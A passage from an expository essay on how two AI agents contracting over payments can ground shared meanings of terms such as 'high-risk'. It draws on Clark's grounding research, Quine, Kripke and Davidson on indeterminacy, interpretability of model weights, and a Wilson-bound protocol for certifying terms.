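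Suppose A has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message failed, with a probability of 1%, or it arrived and the reply failed, with a probability of 99% × 1% = 0.99%. The first is slightly more likely, at 1/1.99, or 50.3%. In that case B has heard nothing, assumes it is an ordinary day and doesn't switch. Even if B would switch in the other case, A's expected gain from switching is

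0.497 × 1,000 − 0.503 × 1,500 ≈ −256 euros,

so A keeps the ordinary rule. If B has received one message and its reply has gone unanswered, B faces the same odds about A and also keeps the ordinary rule. The same argument applies after two messages, three messages and so on, so neither agent would switch even after 200 confirmations.

Most people would switch long before that. The economist Strzalecki treats the game as a classic example of people not following this kind of reasoning to its logical conclusion. The result also depends on how the parties learn the news. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players. But in *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players symmetrically, and they can coordinate as long as messages fail rarely enough.

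Most contractual duties don't have this structure. B can resend a flag until A acknowledges it, and a duplicate does no harm. The problem is serious only when acting alone is worse than not acting, such as when both companies have to change their definition of "high-risk" at the same moment. They could then use an intermediary, accept a small risk or find a better channel. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan describes people who start arranging dinner over unreliable e-mail and then switch to the telephone.

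### Understanding well enough for the purpose

Clark's work starts from the observation that people communicate without being certain they understand each other. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define grounding as the process by which participants try to reach a mutual belief that they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion is stricter for a bank account number than for gossip. It can also differ between participants. For example, a father may keep checking whether his five-year-old has understood an instruction long after the child is satisfied.

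Each contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of understanding it. In one recorded exchange, a man asked a woman whether she and her husband had a car. She replied "have a car?", he said "yeah", and she answered "no". Her first reply showed that she hadn't fully understood, so the acceptance phase wasn't complete until she answered his question.

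The three most common kinds of positive evidence of understanding are acknowledgements such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn such as an answer, and continued attention. If each acceptance needed its own acceptance, the conversation would never get past the first sentence. People avoid this by giving a relevant answer, which both accepts the question and moves the conversation on.

Clark and Brennan also distinguish between noticing that someone has spoken, hearing the words correctly and understanding what the speaker meant. An automatic delivery receipt shows that B's system received a message, and a matching hash shows that the words are correct, but neither is evidence that B understood them.

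How people check that they understand each other depends on the content. In a study of British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated the telephone number back over 70% of the time. Repetition is the right check there because the exact digits matter. To check who or what someone means, people often offer a different description. When one speaker mentioned a young gentleman from the park, the other asked whether this was Joe Wright. If B replies "Understood, I will flag every high-risk payment", it repeats the term "high-risk" without showing how it interprets it. "I will flag first payments to new suppliers above 10,000 euros" would be much more useful, because A could object if it meant something else.

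People try to keep their joint effort low, and the medium affects which checks on understanding take little effort. Clark and Brennan compare seven media on eight properties and list eleven burdens on participants that vary by medium. The table shows four of the properties for three of their media, with an added row for typical messages between agents.

| Medium | Shared surroundings | Received at once | Can be reread | Can be revised before sending |
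|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Telephone | No | Yes | No | No |
| E-mail | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Messages between agents | No | Usually | Yes | Yes |

Face to face, a long pause is awkward, so people start speaking before they have planned the sentence and let the listener help. In e-mail, a delay matters little, but each change of speaker takes effort, so people write more per turn and check their understanding less often. Agents can write, revise and take turns easily, so most of the usual reasons to skip a check don't apply to them. Showing each other things can still be difficult, since agents A and B may hold different information about a payment.

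### Shorter descriptions of the same figures

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) measured how pairs of people settle on a description. In each of eight pairs, the partners sat on opposite sides of a screen with identical sets of 12 cards showing abstract figures from the Chinese puzzle game Tangram. One partner, the director, had the cards in a particular order, and the other, the matcher, had to arrange hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair completed six trials, and after each trial the experimenters told them about any mistakes and reshuffled the cards.

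Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and eight on the last. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Only 2% of the placements were wrong. One director began by describing a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater".

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in a basic exchange (a description, then "okay") | 18% | 55% | 75% | 80% | 88% | 84% |
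| Matcher asked for more description | 36% | 12% | 8% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

Descriptions also got shorter within each trial, as fewer figures remained to be placed. This saving fell from 4.6 words per position on the first trial to 0.4 on the last. If directors had simply used as many words as they needed to distinguish a figure from those remaining, the saving should have been about the same on every trial. The drop suggests that the pairs were relying on descriptions they had already accepted. In earlier experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

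This is a good model of how A and B could settle on a term, with two limitations. The experimenters had the correct order and could point out mistakes, but nobody has the correct answers for "high-risk". Also, "the ice skater" only had to pick out one figure from a fixed set of 12. The partners might have disagreed about whether a thirteenth figure was also an ice skater, just as A and B might disagree about whether the next payment is high-risk.

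### Overhearers and verifiers

In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark added overhearers, who tried to arrange the same figures by listening to a director and a matcher. In the first of two experiments, the overhearers listened to tape recordings. They were less accurate than the matchers even when they heard the whole conversation, and less accurate still when they started at the third round. Even so, overhearers in such experiments do far better than chance, so the descriptions aren't an arbitrary private code.

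Clark's theory attributes the difference to who can take part in the conversation. A matcher who can't find the figure asks for more detail, and the director continues until the matcher is satisfied, then stops even if an overhearer is still confused.

A verifier that has only the transcript of A's and B's negotiation is in a similar position. It can read B's "okay", but it can't ask B what B was agreeing to. It might also misread a phrase that the agents understand because of an earlier exchange. An auditor should therefore be cautious about judging what two agents meant from the final contract or the last few messages.

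The comparison is limited because a verifier, unlike an overhearer, can reread a transcript as often as it likes and may be able to question both agents afterwards. People also often draft contracts with a judge or auditor in mind, while the directors had no reason to help anyone except their partner. The biggest difference is that the director and matcher usually understood each other and the overhearer was missing something, whereas A and B have misunderstood each other about "high-risk". An outsider who doesn't share either reading could be the first to notice that they never discussed small payments to new suppliers.

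### Whether language models check their understanding

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), by Omar Shaikh and colleagues, examines whether language models use three conversational moves that people use to establish common ground: asking what the other person meant (clarification), signalling understanding (acknowledgement), and asking for more detail about something already understood (follow-up). The researchers took conversations between people, including some in which one person offered emotional support. They had models write the expert listener's next turn and compared the models' moves with the person's.

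The models made fewer of these moves than people did and tended to write as if the common ground already existed. Training on people's preferences between answers reduced the moves further. One possible reason is that a rater who sees a single turn often prefers a complete answer over a clarifying question, even when the question would lead to a better conversation.

The group's later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), used logs from three collections of conversations, including WildChat and Bing Chat. Models were about a third as likely as people to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to ask a follow-up question. Grounding failures early in a conversation predicted later breakdowns. The researchers also built a benchmark of 1,740 tasks from public logs, and leading models of the time did poorly on it.

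These results show that the models rarely checked, but are weaker evidence of how often they misunderstood. Someone who asks for a recipe may not want a question in return, and a model can write "I understand" when it has misread the request. The classifier that labelled the moves also made errors, with an average F-score of 0.75. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well ask more questions.

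Both studies compare models with people, so they don't directly show how two agents would ground a term with each other. In one discouraging example, the Agora demonstration, the weather and tour agents both called an incomplete protocol unambiguous. Each gave the other an acknowledgement, which is easy to produce and is weak evidence of shared understanding.

### What more messages can add

Agents can exchange thousands of messages in the time it takes two people to arrange a call, so they could in principle check far more than people do. For some purposes this solves the problem. If 1% of messages fail independently, sending a notice five times leaves a one-in-ten-billion chance that none arrives. The notice still isn't common knowledge, but few businesses would care, and an outage that stops all five messages is a bigger danger.

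More messages help establish shared meaning only if the agents would probably have written something different had they understood the terms differently. Suppose A initially sees a 50% chance that B shares its reading of "high-risk". B would write "understood" whether or not it did, so even a thousand such messages would leave the chance at 50%. A paraphrase is better evidence, because B would often word it differently if it read the term differently. But a paraphrase, like a written definition, can contain words that the agents also interpret differently.

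Verdicts on specific payments are more informative. A and B disagree about 40 of the 1,000 payments in the original example, so each payment they compare has a 4% chance of revealing the problem. Philosophers dispute whether any number of verdicts could fully determine what a speaker means, but a contract doesn't require meaning to be fully determined. Two agents could compare hundreds of payments in minutes, a task that two people would find tedious over the telephone.

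Long exchanges can also make an agreement harder for others to follow. After a thousand messages, A and B might use "type 3 payment" as consistently as the pair in the experiment used "the ice skater", while neither principal knows what it covers. A verifier would have to reconstruct the meaning from the whole history, including exchanges where the agents revised it. To prevent this, the agents could add each definition and disputed case to the contract once they settle it, and have their principals approve the additions.

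## Whether behaviour can settle what an agent means

Some philosophers argue that even a complete record of how a speaker uses words, with a verdict on every case, would not settle what the speaker means. The best-known argument for this view is in the American philosopher W. V. Quine's 1960 book *Word and Object*.

### Translating from scratch

Quine imagines a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess. Once she has worked out the words for yes and no, she can point to another rabbit, ask "gavagai?" and get a yes, then point to an owl and get a no. Quine calls this radical translation, because she has no dictionary or interpreter.

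Her evidence is what Quine calls stimulus meaning, the cases that prompt a speaker to assent to an expression and those that prompt dissent. "Gavagai" and "there's a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as its ear, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so "gavagai" could refer to any of these. Schoenegger and colleagues later built a method for certifying agents' terms based on stimulus meaning.

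Quine argues that a linguist can't confirm that "gavagai" means a whole rabbit by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, she must first translate the expression for "is the same as". If it means "is part of the same rabbit", the speaker would say yes even if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. Quine calls her guesses about how sentences divide into words, and what each word does, analytical hypotheses. Two linguists could start from different hypotheses and write incompatible translation manuals that both fit everything the speaker would ever say.

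Quine concludes that neither manual is the correct one. The argument has three premises:

1. The only facts that bear on translation are facts about how people are disposed to speak and respond.
2. Those facts fit more than one manual.
3. If they don't select one manual, there is no further fact about which is right.

Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor argued against the second premise, saying that more elaborate questions would rule out the odd translations. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a complicated enough translation can fit any new answer. The first premise is probably weaker, since it excludes facts about what happens inside the speaker and about how the word came into the language.

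### Three claims that are easy to confuse

| Claim | What stays open | Is there a fact to find, according to Quine? |
|---|---|---|
| Underdetermination of theory | Which of several theories of the world to accept, when all fit the evidence | Yes, within whichever theory one adopts |
| Inscrutability of reference | Which objects a word refers to, although every sentence keeps its truth value | No |
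| Indeterminacy of translation | What whole sentences mean, so that one may be true in one manual and false in another | No |

Quine regarded the claim about whole sentences as the serious one and argued for it separately. Scientists can usually keep a theory despite conflicting evidence by changing some other assumption, so different theories can fit all possible observations. Suppose two linguists share a theory of the world and match all the speaker's observation sentences, such as "it's raining", to their own. One linguist could attribute their shared theory to the speaker while the other attributes a bizarre theory with the same observable consequences. Nothing the speaker does can show which linguist is right.

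Noam Chomsky objected that Quine's indeterminacy of translation is just the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence. Physicists may have rival theories about tables, but nobody infers that there are no facts about tables. Quine replied that translation would remain undetermined even after we had settled on a complete theory of nature. Robert Kirk's objection is harder to answer. He argued that Quine's reply assumes that the only facts about translation are facts about which observation sentences match, which is very close to what Quine set out to prove. Others object that if Quine were right, people wouldn't know what they themselves mean.

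*The Indeterminacy of Translation and the Inscrutability of Reference* (2020) describes both of Quine's theses as among the most famous in recent philosophy but far from universally accepted. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) restates the indeterminacy of translation as "non-identifiability", a statistical term for cases where the same observations fit several settings of a model. This reading is closer to Chomsky's position than to Quine's, because statisticians normally assume that one of the settings is correct.

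Quine never claimed that translation is impossible in practice. The linguist should write "rabbit", because it makes conversation easier.

### A permutation of three payments

According to Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Quine's favourite argument about reference uses proxy functions, which pair each object with a stand-in. For example, suppose payments 1, 2 and 3 are labelled Ash, Birch and Cedar. A shifted reading reinterprets every word at once, replacing payment 1 with payment 2, payment 2 with payment 3, and payment 3 with payment 1.

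| Expression | Standard reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Ash" | Payment 1 | Payment 2 |
| "Birch" | Payment 2 | Payment 3 |
| "Cedar" | Payment 3 | Payment 1 |
| "is high-risk" | True of 1 | True of 2 |
| "is foreign" | True of 1 and 2 | True of 2 and 3 |
| "came before" | 1 before 2, 1 before 3, 2 before 3 | 2 before 3, 2 before 1, 3 before 1 |

"Ash is high-risk" is true on both readings, because the name and the predicate shift together. "Cedar is foreign" is false on both. "Birch came before Cedar" is true on both, because the shifted "came before" holds between payments 3 and 1. "Some foreign payment is not high-risk" is true on both, because payment 2 makes it true on the standard reading and payment 3 makes it true on the shifted one.

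The same holds for every sentence in this small language. Write f for the shift, r(n) for the payment that a name n originally refers to, and F for the set of payments that a predicate originally applies to. On the shifted reading, "n is F" is true exactly when f(r(n)) belongs to f(F). Because f never sends two payments to the same stand-in, this is so exactly when r(n) belongs to F, which is the original condition. Relations work the same way with pairs. Longer sentences also keep their truth values, because the truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts, and "some" and "every" still range over the same three payments.

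Hilary Putnam extended this kind of argument in 1977 to a complete and ideal theory of the world. Someone might try to rule out the odd readings by adding a condition, such as that a word refers to whatever normally causes people to use it. Putnam answered that the condition is just more words, including "causes", which one can also reinterpret. This answer seems to be the weakest point in his argument, and the usual objection to it is that causes themselves could fix reference, whether or not anyone's description of them has a fixed meaning.

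Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, accepted permutations but thought them harmless. In his example, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. He compared choosing between the standard and shifted schemes to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, where either works as long as nobody mixes them. If A used the standard names with the shifted predicates, "Ash is high-risk" would become false.

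The swapped ontology alignment from earlier produced contradictions for the same reason, because it exchanged the predicates but left the payments' identities alone.

### Grue, quus and the next payment

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Nelson Goodman's puzzle, "grue" applies to green things up to a certain time and to blue things after it. If that time is next January, everyone who has called an emerald "green" has so far used the word exactly as someone who meant "grue" by it would, though the two usages will differ in January.

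"Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that whether a definition needs a date depends on the starting vocabulary. A speaker who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for the reverse, would define "green" as grue until January and bleen afterwards. This symmetry between the definitions doesn't show that "green" and "grue" are equally good for making predictions, and many replies to Goodman start from this point.

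In 1982, Saul Kripke presented a puzzle about rules that he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A person who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions, but if she meant quus, the correct answer is 5.

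She might say that she was following a rule for adding digits. But she has used the words for that rule only finitely many times too, so the sceptic can ask the same question about them. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) traces this regress to Wittgenstein, for whom applying a rule requires an interpretation, which can only consist of further rules. She might say instead that she has always been disposed to answer 125. Kripke replied that her dispositions include a tendency to make mistakes, and that they show what she will say rather than what she ought to say.

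Kripke's answer is that a community's practice of correcting its members makes one continuation right. The weakest step in his sceptical argument may be the demand that meaning addition by "plus" consist in some more basic fact. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) resists that demand by treating norms of correct use as dependent on meaning, rather than the reverse.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the puzzle to language models. They argue that a benchmark is one more finite record of use, so success on it doesn't establish that a model has learned the rule. In one test, they gave models a step-by-step procedure for addition and varied the number of digits. The model Qwen3-32B got 90% of sums right with five digits and 39% with 35 digits. Even at five digits, it had carried out the procedure correctly for only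 24 of its 90 correct sums. In another test, the same model wrote the correct formula for 191 word problems. It then applied its formula correctly to 181 similar problems with ordinary numbers, but to only 90 with much more extreme numbers.

These results illustrate the practical problem that good performance on familiar cases can be a poor guide to unfamiliar ones. If all 1,000 payments in A's and B's test were under 50,000 euros, the two could still give different verdicts on a payment of two million, and the test would not have revealed this. The results don't confirm Kripke's argument, which would apply just as well to a model with perfect scores. A model that loses track of a long sum is also not following some other rule consistently. The models were open ones well behind the best current systems, and Barman and colleagues accept that tools could extend the range.

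### Charity, constraints and natural properties

Davidson replaced Quine's translator with an interpreter, who tries to work out the conditions under which each of a speaker's sentences is true. The interpreter sees that a speaker accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining. To infer what the sentence means, she has to know what the speaker believes about the weather, but she can't discover that belief without knowing what the sentence means. Davidson addresses this with the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and has broadly intelligible beliefs. She can then provisionally attribute a belief to the speaker, infer the sentence's meaning and check it against more sentences.

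Charity doesn't remove all the indeterminacy. Davidson imagined someone who calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can decide that this person means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson held that nothing in the world settles the choice. He concluded only that people can describe the same facts in different ways, not, as Quine did, that there are no facts about meaning.

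A faces the same choice when B calls a first payment to a new supplier "routine". B may use the term differently, or may wrongly believe that the supplier is an old one. Sending B the supplier's registration date and asking again would often help A tell which. If B changed its answer, that would suggest it had lacked a fact, while the same answer would suggest a different concept. Davidson's indeterminacy would remain only if A could always fit the evidence by adjusting both the beliefs and the usage it attributes to B, which seems less likely when B is software that reads a date from a named field. Charity is also risky for a buyer, because it encourages A to assume agreement where it hasn't checked.

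David Lewis, in 1974, asked what would follow if an interpreter knew every physical fact about a man called Karl. He proposed six constraints on any interpretation of Karl:

- Karl mostly believes and desires what he should, given his circumstances (charity).
- His beliefs and desires give him reasons for what he does (rationalization).
- He generally asserts only what he thinks very probably true (truthfulness).
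- The meanings of his sentences follow in a simple way from a finite set of rules (generativity).
- His beliefs normally show in what he says and does (manifestation).
- His meanings and beliefs stay the same whichever language the interpreter uses to describe them (triangle).

Lewis accepted that some mild indeterminacy would remain, as with "gavagai". But he thought that if two radically different interpretations of Karl met all six constraints, this would show only that philosophers had missed a constraint. This is optimistic, since there may be no further constraint.

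In answer to Putnam, Lewis later proposed that, among the interpretations that fit a speaker's usage, the best is the one that assigns the most natural properties. Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things don't, so "green" means green rather than grue. The same preference would favour addition over quus. A related hypothesis about AI, natural abstraction, predicts that different learning systems tend to find the same concepts.

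Lewis treated naturalness as a basic fact about the world and didn't explain why one class is more natural than another, which is the weak step in his argument. Even if he was right, preferring natural classes would help little in settling what "high-risk" means. It would count against a reading that changes on an arbitrary date, but it would give no reason to prefer a rule about new suppliers to one about large amounts, since neither identifies a natural kind as "gold" does.

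### Meaning that neither party fully grasps

Externalists hold that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In a 1975 thought experiment, Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that its rivers contain a different substance, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have the same inner life, but the first person's word "water" would refer to H₂O and the double's to XYZ, even if neither knew any chemistry. Putnam also observed that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his words for them referred to different trees because he relied on people who could tell them apart.

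Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that what a person means depends partly on their community. In his example, a patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor corrects him, because arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argues that the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along, rather than a true belief about something else he called "arthritis". On this view, two people can share a meaning that neither fully understands, because both defer to the same experts.

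Contracts often leave the meaning of a term to an outside authority. A and B can use "sanctioned firm" in the same sense without knowing every name on a government's list. Suppose they also agreed that "high-risk" has whatever meaning fraud investigators give it. Then they would mean the same thing by it, and at least one of them would be wrong about each of the 40 payments on which they differ. An auditor would have a standard to apply, but B would still miss payments until somebody applied it. A contract therefore needs the agents to reach the same verdicts as well as defer to the same authority.

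Externalism is least convincing when no single community clearly sets a word's meaning. Banks, investigators and regulators may use "high-risk" differently, and investigators may disagree among themselves. In that case, even if experts fix the meaning, it is still unclear whose usage A and B inherited.

### Which indeterminacy can harm a contract

The difference between two readings of a contract matters if they would ever require different actions. A permutation that covers every word would not change which actions are required. If an outsider reinterprets all of B's messages through the shifted scheme, B still sends the same flags and A still stops the same payments.

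| Argument | Where the readings come apart | Consequence for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Quine on "gavagai", Putnam, Davidson on "Rome" | In what words refer to, but not in any verdict | None, unless someone mixes two schemes |
| Quine on whole sentences | In claims that no observation could decide | Possible if a duty depends on such a claim, such as what B "could have known" |
| Davidson on "blue" emeralds | In whether a strange verdict comes from meaning or belief | Uncertainty about whether to correct B's data or the wording |
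| Goodman and Kripke | In cases that have not come up | B may let through a payment that A expected it to flag |

A harmful difference in meaning can easily look harmless. If a customer pays a bill in three instalments, A may count one payment and B three. If B earns a fee per payment, the two readings give different total fees. The case resembles Quine's puzzle about rabbits and their parts, but his alternative manual would also reinterpret the number words, so both parties would still agree on the amount owed.

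The harmful kind is also less mysterious than Quine's thesis, because it is ordinary underdetermination. There is normally a fact about what B will do with the next payment, but A doesn't know it, and more evidence reduces that uncertainty.

### What access to the weights would add

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* compares engineers who face a black-box model with Quine's linguist. Engineers who hold the model's weights have more evidence than the linguist did. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes Davidson's project, which starts from behaviour, from Lewis's, which starts from all the physical facts. He adds a third, computational interpretation, which starts from an AI system's structure, weights, activations, history and relevant facts about its environment. Lewis only imagined having complete knowledge of Karl, the person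 to be interpreted, but people can have nearly complete knowledge of the algorithm an AI system runs.

Quine would not have expected examining a model's weights to settle what the model means. He wrote that the indeterminacy of translation "withstands even … the whole truth about nature", and the weights are part of nature. He seems to be right about permutations. An internal state that stands for payment 1 on the standard reading stands for payment 2 on the shifted reading, and the same weights fit both.

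Weights help much more with future cases. Once the weights, surrounding software, inputs and random settings are fixed, they determine B's verdict on any payment. With a copy of B, A could test payments of two million euros, or payments dated next January, before any real ones arrived, which nobody can do with a human speaker. A still couldn't test every payment, and Chalmers notes that some facts about what a program will do are impossible to compute in general. Kripke's point about mistakes also still applies. If the copy ignores a payment of two million euros, A knows that B will too, but can't tell from the weights whether B would be making an error or applying its own concept correctly. The parties need some other standard for that, such as their principals' judgement.

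Researchers also look for a model's concepts in its internal states. One method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a feature from the model's activations. Chalmers points out that a probe needs examples with known answers. For "high-risk", those answers would have to come from A, B or someone else, and a successful probe trained on A's answers would show only that B's model contains the information A uses. Changing the internal state and observing the model's behaviour gives stronger evidence. In a model trained on the board game Othello, researchers altered the state that seemed to represent a black piece so that it represented a white one, and the model's moves changed to suit the new board.

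Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features, don't need a list of concepts in advance. The largest one applied to Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which just under half seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, but also to some other bridges. Chalmers expects a good theory of content will need to consider both what information a state carries and how the system uses it, since theories based on use alone often leave several interpretations open.

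*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses Fodor's disjunction problem to explain why correlation isn't enough to establish what a state represents. If a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, but also when the person sees a horse in bad light, correlation alone can't show that the state represents dogs and occurred by mistake for the horse. It might represent "dog or horse in bad light". Similarly, if a state in B's model becomes active for every payment to a new supplier, it might represent "new supplier" or "no earlier payment in B's database". Both readings fit the same payments until an old supplier's records go missing.

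One response ties content to function, so that a state represents what it is supposed to help the system respond to. Older versions of this theory base function on evolutionary history, which language models lack. Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which function can also come from learning and design. They recommend mechanistic analysis to find out which parts of a model use a given state, and for what. If B's developers trained it to catch newly created shell companies, that would be a reason to call its response to missing records an error. The reason would be weaker if the developers had never thought about missing records.

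In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) adapt the externalism of Kripke, Putnam and Burge, on which the content of a system's outputs depends mostly on its environment and community. They also replace Davidson's principle of charity with a rule that favours the interpretation on which the system knows most. One of their examples is the predicate "high risk". On this approach, B's flag could mean high-risk in the ordinary sense even if no risk officer would recognise B's internal calculations. B's weights alone then couldn't settle what it means, because two identical copies in different settings might mean different things. Chalmers suggests either considering facts about the environment too or settling for "narrow" content, which depends only on a system's internal states.

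According to a review in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, the essential premise of *Making AI Intelligible* is that AI outputs have the contents they seem to have. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects this premise, arguing that words need a speaker's intentions behind them to have a definite interpretation. The dispute is less urgent for A and B than it looks, because even if B's flags had no meaning of their own, the two companies have intentions and could agree on what a flag commits them to.

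A payments company is unlikely to hand its model's weights to a customer, but it could let A submit invented payments and see only the verdicts. A would learn less about why B decides as it does, but it would get the evidence most relevant to the contract.

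## Certifying terms by testing both agents on the same cases

In February 2026, Schoenegger and colleagues published a protocol that tests two agents on the same cases and certifies the terms on which their verdicts rarely conflict. It borrows Quine's idea of stimulus meaning, so it compares the agents' verdicts and ignores how they reach them. For a single term, it works as follows:

1. The parties choose a set of events, such as payments. Each event has a public identifier, so an auditor can later look up the same case.
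2. Each agent gives a verdict on whether the term applies to each event: assent, dissent or neutral.
3. A public ledger records every verdict. Nobody can change an old entry without leaving a trace.
4. A program counts the events on which both agents took a side (k), and how many of these had one agent assenting and the other dissenting (c). The observed contradiction rate is c/k.
5. The program calculates an upper bound on the true contradiction rate, which is the rate the agents would show over all events of this kind. It also calculates coverage, which is k divided by the number of events on which at least one agent took a side.
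6. The program certifies the term if the upper bound is no higher than a chosen limit and coverage is no lower than a chosen floor.

The agents then use only certified terms for decisions that require agreement, a rule called core-guarded reasoning in the protocol. They can still use other terms for exploration and low-stakes messages. Anyone with access to the ledger can repeat the calculation, so this is a kind of machine verification that concerns meaning as well as text.

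The upper bound is needed because a small sample can look better than the truth. The protocol uses a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

u = [p + z²/(2k) + z √(p(1 − p)/k + z²/(4k²))] / (1 + z²/k),

where p is c/k and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose two agents both take a side on 80 payments and contradict each other on one. The observed rate is 1.25%, but the upper bound is 5.4%, so the term would fail a 5% limit.

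### How many cases a certificate needs

If the agents never contradict each other, the formula reduces to z²/(k + z²), or about 2.71/(k + 2.71). Ten cases without a contradiction give an upper bound of 21%. The table shows how many such cases are needed for stricter limits and compares Wilson's formula with an exact binomial calculation.

| Limit on the contradiction rate | Cases needed (Wilson) | Chance that a term exactly at the limit passes | Cases needed (exact) |
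|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52 | 6.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 268 | 6.8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,703 | 6.7% | 2,995 |

The third column shows that the guarantee is slightly overstated. Schoenegger and colleagues state that a certified term's true rate is within the limit with at least 95% probability, because Wilson's bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time. But Wilson's bound is an approximation, and a term with a true rate of 5% has a 6.9% chance (0.95⁵²) of getting through 52 cases without a contradiction.

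The size of this error depends on the number of cases. Liu and Kott's *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* compared ten methods on samples of 30. For low rates, Wilson's upper bound was usually too cautious, but at some rates it fell short of its stated confidence. Only the exact method never fell short. Wilson's bound also falls short when an operator stops at the smallest sample that can pass. With 80 cases instead of 52, the same term would pass only 1.7% of the time.

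Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson's formula over the exact method for small tests of language models, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. But their experiments concern intervals with both a lower and an upper end, and Liu and Kott warn that a method can do well on those and worse on a single bound, since errors at the two ends can offset each other. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require exact intervals so that the actual confidence never falls below the stated level. For a 5% limit, the exact method needs seven extra cases, which seems worthwhile for a guarantee that holds as stated.

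The cases in the sample must also be independent. Bowyer and colleagues show that standard error bars can be badly wrong when test questions come in related groups. If 50 payments came from ten customers, and each agent treated all of a customer's payments alike, the sample would provide about as much information as ten independent cases, and the upper bound would be near 21% again.

### Many terms and many certificates

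A 95% confidence level describes how often the method lets a bad term through, not what share of the certified terms are good. Suppose two agents test 200 terms on 52 cases each. They never contradict each other on ten of the terms, but over the long run they contradict each other in just over 5% of cases on each of the other 190. All ten good terms pass, but so do about 13 of the bad ones, so more than half of the certificates are wrong. This is most likely when the agents' vocabularies differ widely, which is also when they most need the test.

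The usual remedy is to require higher confidence for each term. To keep the chance of any wrong certificate below 5% across 20 terms, the agents could test each term at 99.75% confidence, which takes 117 cases per term under the exact method.

Disagreements can also add up when a clause contains several terms. The clause "hold any high-risk payment to a new supplier unless the customer has confirmed it in writing without undue delay" has about five terms that could cause a dispute. If the agents contradict each other on 5% of payments for each term, and never on the same payments, they could disagree about the clause on up to 25% of payments. The real figure would probably be lower, because a dispute about "in writing" doesn't matter if the payment isn't high-risk. But Schoenegger and colleagues guarantee agreement only on each certified term separately, so the parties can't assume the 5%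 limit applies to the whole clause.

Certifying each term to 1% would bring the worst case down to 5%, but would require 299 cases per term. It would usually take fewer cases to treat the whole clause as one term and ask both agents whether they would hold each payment. That takes 59 cases if they never disagree. It also deals with compounds, which Schoenegger's group lists as a limitation. Two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but differ on "high-risk", and only a test of the full phrase would show the difference.

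### The payment contract under this test

A and B contradict each other about "high-risk payment" on 40 of the 1,000 payments. If both take a side on every payment, the upper bound on their contradiction rate is 5.1%, so the term would fail a 5% limit. It would pass the 6% limit that Schoenegger and colleagues used in their experiment with language models, even though B would miss 35 of the 80 payments that A flags as high-risk.

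The contradiction rate is the raw disagreement rate, so it has the same weakness as the 96% agreement calculated at the start. Adding 9,000 more routine payments to the test would lower the upper bound to about 0.5%, and the retailer would learn little from the certificate about the service it was buying.

The parties can fix this by choosing the cases differently. If each agent nominates payments it considers high-risk, the test cases come from the 85 that at least one of them would flag, and the agents contradict each other on 47% of those. Even testing just ten payments picked at random from A's 80 would leave only a 0.2% chance of finding no contradiction. The protocol takes the test events as given, so it allows the parties to choose cases this way but doesn't require it.

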